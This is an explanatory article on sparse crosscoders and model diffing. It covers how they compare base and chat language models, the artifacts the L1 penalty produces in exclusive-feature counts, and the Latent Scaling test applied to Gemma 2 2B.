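# Crosscoders and model diffing: finding concepts that one AI model has and another lacks

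## What is model diffing, and why look for concepts that only one model has?

Model diffing compares the internals of two AI models to find what differs between them. The name comes from programming, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program so that a reviewer can read only those lines. A neural network consists of a very large number of learned values, and a list of the ones that changed would mean nothing to a reader. Model diffing therefore compares concepts, checking, for example, whether only one of the models has an internal representation of refusing a request. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. It learns a single list of concepts for both models and measures how strongly each model represents each concept.

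Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018, which studied how neural networks work inside. A software reviewer who has approved one version of a program checks only the changes in the next, and a safety reviewer might likewise check how a new model differs from one already in use. A 2019 forum post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, gave an early public description of the idea. The post, which relays the thinking of the team's leader, proposes tracking a model through training in a form that a human overseer could inspect. The *Model Diffing* topic page on the forum LessWrong credits the post with introducing the phrase and also records a narrower usage that covers only the changes made by fine-tuning.

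Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as a web page would. Developers then train the model further, or fine-tune it, on example conversations and human or automatic ratings until it behaves as an assistant. The result is a chat model. The base model and its chat version are the natural first pair to diff. Lindsey and colleagues point to earlier findings that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal structure in place, so the differences might be few enough to read through. They also note that in many theoretical arguments about AI risk, the danger comes from fine-tuning, particularly fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards.

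Researchers were comparing networks long before this, but mostly with scores that summarise how similar two whole representations are. Such a score can show that two models are nearly alike, but not which concept accounts for the remaining difference, which is what matters in a safety review. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also argues that as models become more complex, an account of what changed becomes more useful compared with a full analysis of each new model.

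### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer takes in information from earlier tokens, transforms it, and adds the result to the list. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. An activation with D numbers is a point in D-dimensional space, and D stays the same however much the model learns in training.

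It would be convenient if each number in the list stood for one thing. Mostly it doesn't: a single unit often responds to several concepts with no evident connection. What seems to work better is to treat a concept as a direction in the space, a particular mixture of all the numbers. The classic illustration concerns the vectors that language models learn for words. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen", as though royalty and gender each had a direction of their own. On this view an activation is approximately a sum,

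$$x \approx \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots$$

where each $v_i$ is the direction for one concept and each $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the concept is present on this token.

Treating concepts as straight directions in a model's activation space is an approximation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), presents evidence for this view, including simple classifiers that read concepts off activations in many models. It also presents counterexamples, in which some concepts lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting parts of the space. Nearly all model diffing methods assume straight directions, so they can miss concepts like these.

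### More concepts than dimensions

In a space of D dimensions, at most D directions can all be perpendicular to one another. If every concept needed its own perpendicular direction, a model could hold at most D concepts, which seems far too few for what language models can do. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more than D concepts by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between them.

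Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. They trained it to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually zero, the network stored more than two, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then, as the features became rarer still, in other arrangements.

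A small example shows why it matters that features are rare. Suppose a toy network represents five features as directions spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is on at strength 1, its two neighbours each give a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the other two read about −0.81. The network then subtracts a small constant and sets anything negative to zero, which clears all four false readings. But if two features that are not neighbours are on, each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, and the absent feature between them reads 0.62, so the network gets all three wrong. This almost never happens if features seldom occur together, so the network can store the extra features with few errors. Most concepts in text are rare enough for this, since most sentences have nothing to do with bridges, Byzantine art or divide-by-zero errors.

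The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, D. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats superposition as settled in real models, because researchers have recovered millions of features from a model with far fewer dimensions. Barez and colleagues are rightly more cautious. The recovery method can find readable features even without superposition, so the number recovered is weak evidence of how many concepts the model represents. Some of the overlap between directions is also meaningful rather than noise. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a small set of directions with human ratings and found that related concepts point in related directions, apparently because the overlap encodes the relation.

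### How a sparse autoencoder recovers them

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, separate network that tries to undo the packing. It learns a large dictionary of features. Each feature has a strength on every token and a fixed direction, called its decoder vector. The SAE takes an activation x, computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for every feature (negative values become zero), and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of decoder vectors:

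$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here b is a constant offset. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training adjusts the encoder, the vectors and the offset to make the following quantity small, on average over a large sample of tokens:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|v_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, increases with the strength of each feature, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild activations from thousands of weakly active features that mean nothing individually. The penalty pushes it to represent each token with a handful of features that fit well. Each feature's strength is multiplied by the length of its decoder vector, $\|v_i\|$, because otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction,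 by halving all its strengths and doubling all its vectors.

An SAE learns its features without being given their meanings. After training it, researchers look at the text on which a feature is strongest and name what they see. Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model released in 2024, using activations from its middle layer and dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones included other landmarks and similar bridges. It was also the most active feature on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several other languages. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the SAE was trained only on text.

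The feature's correlation with the bridge doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Steering tests this by adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model is running and observing how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set another feature, active on dialogue and the idea of an assistant, to minus two times its maximum, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a person. Steering is good evidence that a direction has causal influence, though a large change may also disturb other features.

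An SAE's dictionary can easily lack a concept that is in the model. In the same experiment, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. About 65 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

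### Searching without knowing what to look for

The older way to find a concept in a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's activations. A probe needs labelled examples, so to find out whether a model represents sarcasm, someone has to think of sarcasm, collect sarcastic and sincere sentences, and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about sarcasm, but the probe doesn't detect anything else they contain.

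Researchers can train a probe on the right subject but the wrong concept. For example, they disagreed about whether a network trained on the board game Othello represented the board linearly. They had first looked for "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", but the network represented the same information as "the player to move has a piece here" and "the other player has a piece here". With an SAE, researchers don't have to guess the concepts in advance.

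SAEs have a poor record on concepts that are known in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review two large evaluations. The first covered 113 yes-or-no questions about text, and classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. The second covered 500 concepts, and several simple methods beat the SAE at detecting a concept, while plain prompting beat it at steering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its SAE research in response to results like these. Peng and colleagues accept the findings but argue that they concern tasks where the concept is an input. When the task is to find the concept, such as what a model represents while it adds two numbers, a probe has nothing to train on, but a dictionary such as an SAE still gives an answer. This applies even to ordinary concepts, if the researcher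 could not have named them beforehand.

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?", and removed the features that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, ghosts and souls, being trapped or confined, and employees doing a service job. Someone studying how a chatbot represents itself probably wouldn't think to build a probe for ghosts. The researchers warned against reading much into the list, since a model might use a feature for emotions just to say that it has none.

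Model diffing is largely an open-ended search, because the person comparing two models usually doesn't know what changed. Researchers can use it to audit a training stage by listing the concepts that stage added and checking whether any are unwelcome. They can also use it to check whether a model trained on a single field, such as chemistry or computer code, has picked up concepts of people or of itself.

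### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a crosscoder compares a base model with its chat version and learns a feature for admitting earlier mistakes. The feature's decoder vector has an ordinary length in the chat model and a length near zero in the base model. This evidence doesn't establish that fine-tuning gave the model the concept of admitting a mistake. That conclusion combines three claims, and the evidence so far supports only the weakest.

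The weakest claim is that the crosscoder's dictionary lists the feature for only one model. This claim describes the crosscoder, and anyone can check it by measuring two vectors. It may not hold if the crosscoder is trained again. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features.

A stronger claim is that only the chat model represents the concept this way. This claim is about the models' activations, and the crosscoder's result can be wrong. Fine-tuning may have rotated a direction that the base model already had, and current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated representation from a new one.

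The strongest claim is that the base model lacks the concept altogether. Proving it would require ruling out every other way the base model could represent the concept, including at a different layer, along a curve, or spread across several more general features. A failed probe wouldn't be enough, since the probe may have been too simple to find the concept. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar example, a feature for confessing faults, and point out that the original model may still have representations that could steer it into confessing. Pretraining text is full of apologies and corrections, so a base model very probably has some concept of admitting a mistake, even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

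## How does a crosscoder sort features into shared and exclusive?

Researchers sort a crosscoder's features after training by comparing the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors, one for each model. If one model's vector is close to zero, they list the feature as exclusive to the other model. The accuracy of this list depends on how the crosscoder was trained, and some small design choices in training change the list a great deal.

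Lindsey and colleagues first built crosscoders to study the layers of a single model. Many concepts persist from one layer to the next, so SAEs trained separately on each layer learn the same concepts repeatedly. A crosscoder reads several layers at once and rebuilds all of them from one set of feature strengths, so a concept that persists needs only one feature. The arithmetic is the same when the layers belong to different models.

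### From two activations to one set of strengths

To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers run the same text through both and record each model's activation at the same layer for every token. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number or size of the layers, so layer 13 of one model corresponds to layer 13 of the other. Researchers usually choose the middle layer, where Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expected to find the richest representations. This produces a list of activation pairs $(x^A, x^B)$, with A for the base model and B for the chat model. Neither model changes at any point. For models with about two billion parameters, Minder and colleagues estimate that collecting each model's activations takes about eight hours on one high-end processor, and training the crosscoder takes another ten.

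If one model's activations are longer overall than the other's, that model tends to get longer decoder vectors for every feature, including the shared ones. For example, if the chat model's activations were 20 per cent longer throughout, a perfectly shared feature would appear to belong slightly more to the chat model. To correct for this, the published code of an open replication by Connor Kissane and colleagues, *crosscoder model diff replication*, multiplies each model's activations by a constant so that the average length is the same in both. It also discards the first token of every sequence, because activations there tend to be unusually long. Minder and colleagues saw a shift towards the chat model in their shared features and concluded that the chat model amplifies what it shares with the base model. Rescaling would have hidden this shift.

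The crosscoder then computes one strength per feature from the pair:

$$f_i = \max\left(0,\; e_i^A \cdot x^A + e_i^B \cdot x^B + k_i\right)$$

Here $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$ are the feature's encoder vectors, one for each model, and $k_i$ is a learned constant. Each encoder vector measures how far its model's activation points in a certain direction, and the crosscoder adds the two measurements. Some later versions, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), average them instead. This doesn't change what the crosscoder can represent, since doubling the encoder vectors' lengths would cancel the halving.

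From these strengths, the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own decoder vectors and its own constant offset:

$$\hat{x}^A = b^A + \sum_i f_i\, v_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i\, v_i^B$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the crosscoder had only two features, with all offsets at zero. Feature 1 stands for French text, and its decoder vector is (1, 0) in both models. Feature 2 stands for refusing a request, and its decoder vector is (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the chat model. On some token, the base model's activation is (3, 0) and the chat model's is (3, 2). Feature 1 has the encoder vector (0.5, 0) for each model, so its strength is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Feature 2 has the encoder vectors (0, 0) for the base model and (0, 1) for the chat model, so its strength is 0 + 2 = 2. The rebuilt base activation is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0) = (3,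 0), and the rebuilt chat activation is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2). Both match the original activations exactly. Feature 2 is exclusive to the chat model because its decoder vector is zero in the base model.

Each feature has a single strength on a given token, shared by both models, so a crosscoder matches features across the models by the tokens on which they are active. One feature can therefore have decoder vectors that point in quite different directions in the two models. Older methods that fitted a single set of directions to every layer did not allow this. The shared strength also means that "exclusive" describes only the decoder. A feature with no decoder vector in the base model may still have an encoder vector there, so its strength may depend partly on the base model's activations.

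During training, the encoder vectors, decoder vectors and constants all change together to make one quantity small, on average over the tokens:

$$\|x^A-\hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B-\hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|v_i^A\| + \|v_i^B\|\right)$$

The first two terms are the errors in rebuilding each model's activations, and the third is the L1 penalty, as in an SAE. To help the crosscoder train well, the replication code raises λ gradually over the first 5 per cent of training. Minder and colleagues found that the starting length of the decoder vectors was crucial to training their crosscoders successfully.

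### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

A crosscoder is nearly the same as an ordinary SAE trained on $x^A$ and $x^B$ joined end to end. They differ only in the penalty. An SAE would penalize the length of the two decoder vectors joined into one, $\sqrt{\|v_i^A\|^2 + \|v_i^B\|^2}$, while a crosscoder penalizes the sum of their separate lengths, $\|v_i^A\| + \|v_i^B\|$.

The difference matters most when one of the vectors is short. If a feature's decoder vector has length 1 in the chat model and a small length s in the base model, the base model's vector adds s to the summed penalty but only $\sqrt{1+s^2} - 1$, or about $s^2/2$, to the joined penalty. For s = 0.05, it adds 0.05 to the summed penalty, forty times the roughly 0.00125 it adds to the joined one.

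Now suppose the base model's activations do contain a trace of the feature, pointing the same way as its decoder vector. Let the trace have length t, measured on the same scale as s. If the feature has strength f whenever it is active, and everything else stays fixed, the part of the quantity that depends on s is

$$f^2 (t-s)^2 + \lambda f s$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $s = t - \lambda/(2f)$, or $s = 0$ if that is negative. With λ = 2 and f = 10, the threshold λ/(2f) is 0.1, so a trace of 0.3 gives the base model a decoder vector of length 0.2, and a trace of 0.05 gives it none. Under the joined penalty, a trace of 0.05 would give a vector of length about 0.045, and any trace would leave some length behind. The summed penalty therefore produces a gap between features that have a vector in the base model and features that don't. It also erases real traces that fall below the threshold,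 which is one of the faults of the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues later documented.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later note from the same Anthropic team, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report that, consistent with the arithmetic, the summed penalty produced features with a substantial decoder vector in only one model in their experiments, and the joined penalty did not.

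Lindsey and colleagues also chose the sum because it lets researchers compare a crosscoder's training score directly with those of two separate SAEs. Under the sum, a shared feature with length 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty per unit of strength, the same as two separate SAEs would add together for that concept. Under the joined penalty it adds only 1.41, which favors sharing. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the joined version rebuilds activations more accurately for a given number of active features, and say it may be the better choice for anyone who has no interest in exclusive features or in that comparison.

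### The relative decoder norm

After training, researchers reduce each feature's two lengths to one number, the relative decoder norm. In its simplest form it is the chat model's share of the total length:

$$R_i = \frac{\|v_i^B\|}{\|v_i^A\| + \|v_i^B\|}$$

R is 1 when only the chat model has a decoder vector for the feature, 0 when only the base model does, and 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long. If the vector's length is 1.0 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model, R is 1.0/(1.0 + 0.05), or about 0.95.

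Minder and colleagues use a different formula. They take the difference between the two lengths, divide it by the larger length, and rescale the result so that it also runs from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|v_i^B\| - \|v_i^A\|}{\max(\|v_i^A\|, \|v_i^B\|)}\right)$$

For the same feature this gives ½ × (1 + 0.95), or 0.975. The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 and nowhere else:

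| Length in the base model, if the length in the chat model is 1.0 | Share of the total length | Rescaled difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.925 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The disagreement matters because papers use different cut-offs. Minder and colleagues count a feature as exclusive to the chat model at 0.9 or above on their scale, which allows a base vector up to a fifth as long as the chat vector. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a relative norm above 0.95. If theirs is the simple share, the base vector can be at most about a twentieth as long, so a feature whose base vector is 0.15 times as long as its chat vector is exclusive under the first rule but not the second. The cut-offs for shared features differ too. The replication code treats shares between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared, which includes a feature whose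 base vector is half as long as its chat vector. That feature scores 0.75 on Minder and colleagues' scale, where the shared band is 0.4 to 0.6, so they count it as neither shared nor exclusive.

Both formulas remain in use, and papers credit both to Lindsey and colleagues. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares snapshots of one model from different points in pretraining, and *Delta-Crosscoder* both define the relative decoder norm as a share of total length. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses the rescaled difference to compare an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some parts of the network. The direction of the scale also varies. A value near 1 marks a feature of the base model in *Delta-Crosscoder* but a feature of the chat model for Minder and colleagues. Before comparing two papers' counts of exclusive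 features, a reader has to check the formula, the cut-off and the direction.

Some researchers avoid a fixed cut-off by ranking the features and taking the most extreme. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* took the 500 features furthest towards each of two separately built models, Llama and Qwen. The mean share was 0.89 for the Llama features and 0.17 for the Qwen features, so even the features that looked most exclusive typically had a decoder vector in the other model an eighth to a fifth as long as the one in their own. That crosscoder used BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active but doesn't directly penalize decoder length, so nothing pushed the short vectors to zero.

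The relative decoder norm does not measure direction, so two decoder vectors of equal length give 0.5 whether they point the same way or opposite ways. For shared features, researchers also compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point opposite ways.

### The first comparison: Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

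Lindsey and colleagues published the first model diff with a crosscoder in October 2024. They trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to make it. A histogram of the features' relative decoder norms showed three obvious clusters, with a small one near each end of the scale and a much larger one in the middle. Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to the base model, and a similar number to the fine-tuned one. Together, these exclusive features made up about 1 per cent of the dictionary or slightly less.

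This appeared to be the short, readable list of differences that researchers had hoped to get from model diffing, and some entries made sense. Several features exclusive to the base model were active on the kinds of conversations between a person and an assistant that Anthropic trains Claude not to have. One of these features was active on dialogues with a smartphone assistant.

Lindsey and colleagues picked their examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features. When they instead started from a token that interested them and looked at which features were active there, they often found something clear. That is a weaker use of the method, though, because someone has to know where to look. The team asked readers to treat the note as preliminary work, like results presented at a lab meeting.

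For almost all shared features, the two decoder vectors were closely aligned, which suggests that each feature represents the same concept in both models. For a few thousand, however, the similarity was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these base-model concepts in a new way, but did not investigate. If they were right, the relative decoder norm misses a substantial part of what fine-tuning changed, because it classifies these features as shared. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later looked at such features in smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they were often active on a single token in particular contexts. The exclusive features in the same comparisons were active about ten times as often as shared ones and frequently had no clear meaning, so the misaligned shared features may be easier to interpret.

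The experiment did not test whether the base model lacked the concepts on the fine-tuned model's list. Minder and colleagues later argued that the L1 penalty largely produces the clean three-way split.

### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Claude's internals are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic could check the result directly. Within days, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose base and chat versions anyone can download. The team also released the crosscoder and the code.

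Their crosscoder had 16,384 features, about a sixtieth as many as Anthropic's. They trained it on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens of text. Half the text came from the Pile, a large collection of documents, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations between people and chatbots. They set λ to 2 and used default settings from their earlier work on SAEs without tuning them systematically.

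The team formatted the conversations with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels for both models. Gemma's chat version expects special marker tokens around each turn, but these often broke the base model, and giving them only to the chat model would have meant that the two models read different text. The team accepted that using plain labels might miss features that are active on the markers.

On an average token, 81 features were active, and together they explained about 78 per cent of the variation in each model's activations. To test how much the missing part mattered, the team replaced each model's real activations with the rebuilt ones and measured how well it still predicted the next token. By the usual measure, this preserved 95 per cent of the model's performance. That measure is generous because its zero point is a model with all its activations at that layer wiped out. Prediction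 error rose by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model, which means each model typically gave the correct next token only about 60 to 65 per cent of the probability it had given before. The dictionary therefore missed much of what the two models represent at that layer, along with any differences between them in the part it missed.

The relative decoder norms again formed three clusters, and the great majority of shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors, though a few had low or negative similarity. But about 225 features were exclusive to the chat model and only about 60 to the base model, whereas Anthropic had found nearly equal numbers. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether the cause was Gemma or their own training setup. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who kept finding equal numbers in Anthropic's models, took the Gemma result as a sign that the method does not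 itself produce equal numbers.

These counts can change with the sorting method. Minder and colleagues sorted the same crosscoder's features with their own formula and cut-offs and got 265 exclusive to the chat model, 98 exclusive to the base model, 14,652 shared and 1,369 that fit none of the three groups. The crosscoder had not changed, so the difference between 60 and 98 base-exclusive features presumably comes from how each team sorted them.

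A different setup changed the counts much more. Minder and colleagues trained their own L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same two models, with 73,728 features and Gemma's official markers in the text. It listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 as exclusive to the base model. Many of the chat-exclusive features were active mainly on the markers. A crosscoder can only list differences that show up on the text it is given, and Minder and colleagues suggest that the replication may have found so few exclusive features because its text lacked the markers and its dictionary was smaller.

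Kissane and colleagues examined a handful of features closely and presented the most interesting ones. One shared feature was active at the end of acronyms in brackets and made both models more likely to close the bracket. A feature exclusive to the chat model was active at the end of a user's instruction, often just before the assistant began its reply. The features exclusive to the base model were often hard to interpret, but one seemed to be active as the assistant started to respond. The team wondered whether fine-tuning has to delete the base model's outdated representation of such exchanges and replace it.

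A reader's comment under the post suggests that fine-tuning might instead have made the concept active in the chat model all the time. Its strength there would no longer vary with its strength in the base model, so the crosscoder could not match the two. The constant offset $b^B$ would absorb the chat model's copy without adding to the penalty. The dictionary would then list the concept as exclusive to the base model, even though the chat model has it on every token. The team did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the formulas.

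## Why do some features look exclusive when both models have them?

Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them seemed like noise to human readers (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*). Chat training should add concepts people can recognise, such as declining a request, so the team suspected that the base model also had many of the 3,176 features. They traced the problem to the L1 penalty.

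The penalty can produce a false exclusive feature in two ways. It can shrink the base model's decoder vector to zero for a concept that is weaker in that model, which the team calls Complete Shrinkage. It can also let the crosscoder split one concept into two features, one for each model, which they call Latent Decoupling ("latent" means feature here).

### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose a concept points the same way in both models but has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. For simplicity, let the feature's own strength be 1 whenever the concept is present. As with the faint traces that the summed penalty erases, the base model's decoder vector takes the length d that minimises (0.3 − d)² + λd, which is d = 0.3 − λ/2. This length reaches zero at λ = 0.6. The base model's activations still contain the concept at strength 0.3, but the dictionary no longer represents it in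 that model.

The same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 1 − λ/2, which is 0.7 at λ = 0.6. The penalty shortens both vectors by the same amount, so the shorter one reaches zero first.

Minder and colleagues' cut-off wrongly classifies the feature as exclusive to the chat model once its base vector is a fifth as long as its chat vector. This happens at λ = 0.25, where the lengths are 0.175 and 0.875. That is less than half the penalty needed to erase the base vector.

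Researchers already knew a milder form of this problem from SAEs, where the L1 penalty makes active features appear weaker than they are and so reduces accuracy somewhat. In a crosscoder, the penalty can also change the conclusion about which model has a concept, because researchers judge that from the decoder lengths.

### Latent Decoupling

The other fault can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. Minder and colleagues describe a concept that has the same direction in both models but, because of fine-tuning, is active on somewhat different text in each. In an invented example, a concept of apology is active in both models on 80 tokens, only in the chat model on 15, and only in the base model on 5. Its strength is 1 whenever it is active, and every decoder vector that represents it has length 1.

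The most informative dictionary would have three features for this concept: a shared feature active on the 80 tokens where both models have it, a feature exclusive to the chat model active on the 15 where only that model has it, and a feature exclusive to the base model active on the 5 where only that model has it. But two features can reconstruct the activations equally well: one exclusive to the chat model and active on all 95 tokens where that model has the concept, and one exclusive to the base model and active on all 85 tokens where that model has it.

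The L1 penalty is the same for both versions. On each token where it is active, a shared feature adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty, and an exclusive feature adds 1. The total is 80 × 2 + 15 + 5 = 180 for the three-entry version and 95 + 85 = 180 for the two-entry version. The two-entry version also leaves room in the dictionary for another feature, so a crosscoder with a limited dictionary may learn that version. The dictionary would then contain an apology feature exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the same concept on 80 of the 95 tokens where the feature is active.

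The reconstructed base activation still contains the concept, because the feature exclusive to the base model adds it. After Complete Shrinkage, no feature adds the concept for the base model, so it ends up in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues use this difference to tell the two faults apart.

Their L1 crosscoder did contain such pairs, in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of 1. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had deliberately produced something similar using synthetic activations for two artificial models that drew on a common pool of concepts. They gave each concept a probability of being active in both models at once. For concepts with a low probability, the crosscoder learned exclusive features in both models, even though both models had every concept.

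### Latent Scaling

To find out how many of the 3,176 features were false, the team needed a measure of a concept's presence in the base model that didn't rely on the base model's decoder vector, since that vector might be zero for the very reason they were investigating. Their solution, Latent Scaling, takes a feature's strength $f_t$ on each token t and its decoder vector in the chat model, $v^B$, and finds the multiple of that feature that best fits the base model's activations $x^A_t$:

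$$\beta^A=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_t\left\|\beta f_t v^B-x^A_t\right\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a single unknown. Expanding the square gives a term in β², a term in β and a constant, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta^A=\frac{\sum_t f_t\,(v^B\cdot x^A_t)}{\|v^B\|^2\sum_t f_t^2}$$

The numerator measures how far the base model's activations point along the feature's direction, counting only tokens where the feature is active and giving more weight to tokens where it is stronger. The denominator is the value the numerator would have if the activations contained exactly one copy of the feature. So β is 1 if the base model has a full copy and 0 if it has none.

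Even a concept that only the chat model has may not give a $\beta^A$ of exactly 0, because superposition makes its direction overlap with those of other concepts. Minder and colleagues therefore calculate $\beta^B$ in the same way from the chat model's activations and use the ratio $\beta^A/\beta^B$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

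In the shrinkage example at λ = 0.6, the feature has strength 1 and a chat decoder vector of length 0.7. The base model's activations contain the concept at strength 0.3, so $\beta^A$ is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The chat model's contain it at strength 1, so $\beta^B$ is 1/0.7, or 1.43. The ratio $\beta^A/\beta^B$ is 0.3, the concept's true relative strength in the base model. The decoder vectors' lengths, 0 and 0.7, had made the concept look absent from the base model.

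A single ratio shows that a feature is suspect but not which fault caused it. To identify the fault, the team splits each activation into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the error it leaves, then fits the feature to each part separately. The reconstruction ratio compares the two models' reconstructed activations, and the error ratio compares their errors. Both ratios divide the base model's β by the chat model's, although an early printing of the reconstruction ratio mistakenly had "base" in both places.

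For the shrunken feature, the rebuilt base activation contains nothing of the concept, so the reconstruction ratio is 0. All of the base model's 0.3 is in its error. The chat model's error needs some care, because a feature that fits the chat model well leaves almost nothing of itself there, and the ratio would then divide by a number close to zero. Adding the feature's own contribution back to the chat error before fitting avoids this. Here that gives 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, and an error ratio of 0.3. (Without the correction the ratio would be 1, since the penalty took 0.3 off both models.)

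The apology feature shows the opposite result. It is active on 95 tokens, and the rebuilt base activation contains the concept on 80 of them, so the reconstruction ratio is 80/95, or 0.84. The error ratio is 0.

Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The shrunken feature's error ratio is too high, and so is the apology feature's reconstruction ratio. These cut-offs are judgement calls. The team also calculated the ratios for a sample of shared features to see what values to expect when both models have a concept.

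### What the test found in Gemma 2 2B

The crosscoder in this test read layer 13 of the model's 26 layers and averaged about 100 active features per token. The team calculated both ratios for all 3,176 supposedly chat-exclusive features on 50 million tokens.

Both faults were common. Many of the features had reconstruction ratios in the same range as the shared features, a sign of Latent Decoupling. Some had error ratios as high as about 0.5, a sign of Complete Shrinkage. The team counted a feature as falsely exclusive if its ratio was above 0.6, which was true of 2,132 features (67 per cent).

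That count depends on the cut-off. Only 201 features scored below 0.4, and only 13 below 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.8, most of the list would count as exclusive, but that would be an odd label for a feature that is four-fifths as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

A separate measurement supports the result. The team had a language model describe each feature from examples of text where it was active, then tested how well the description distinguished new examples from similar text where the feature was inactive. In the L1 crosscoder, the features worst affected by the two faults scored significantly lower, so the false entries account for much of the apparent noise in the list. The agreement matters because Latent Scaling uses only the activations and the decoder vectors, while the descriptions use only text.

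The faults also appear in the crosscoder from the open replication. When Minder and colleagues applied the same test to it, 17.7 per cent of its 265 chat-exclusive features had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95 per cent of shared features. The error ratios were even higher than in their own crosscoder, so many of those features probably suffer from Complete Shrinkage. Some of the 265 features still looked clearly specific to the chat model.

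### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

Dumas and colleagues attribute both faults to the L1 penalty, which limits the total strength of the active features, although researchers want to limit how many are active. BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues developed for SAEs, limits that number directly.

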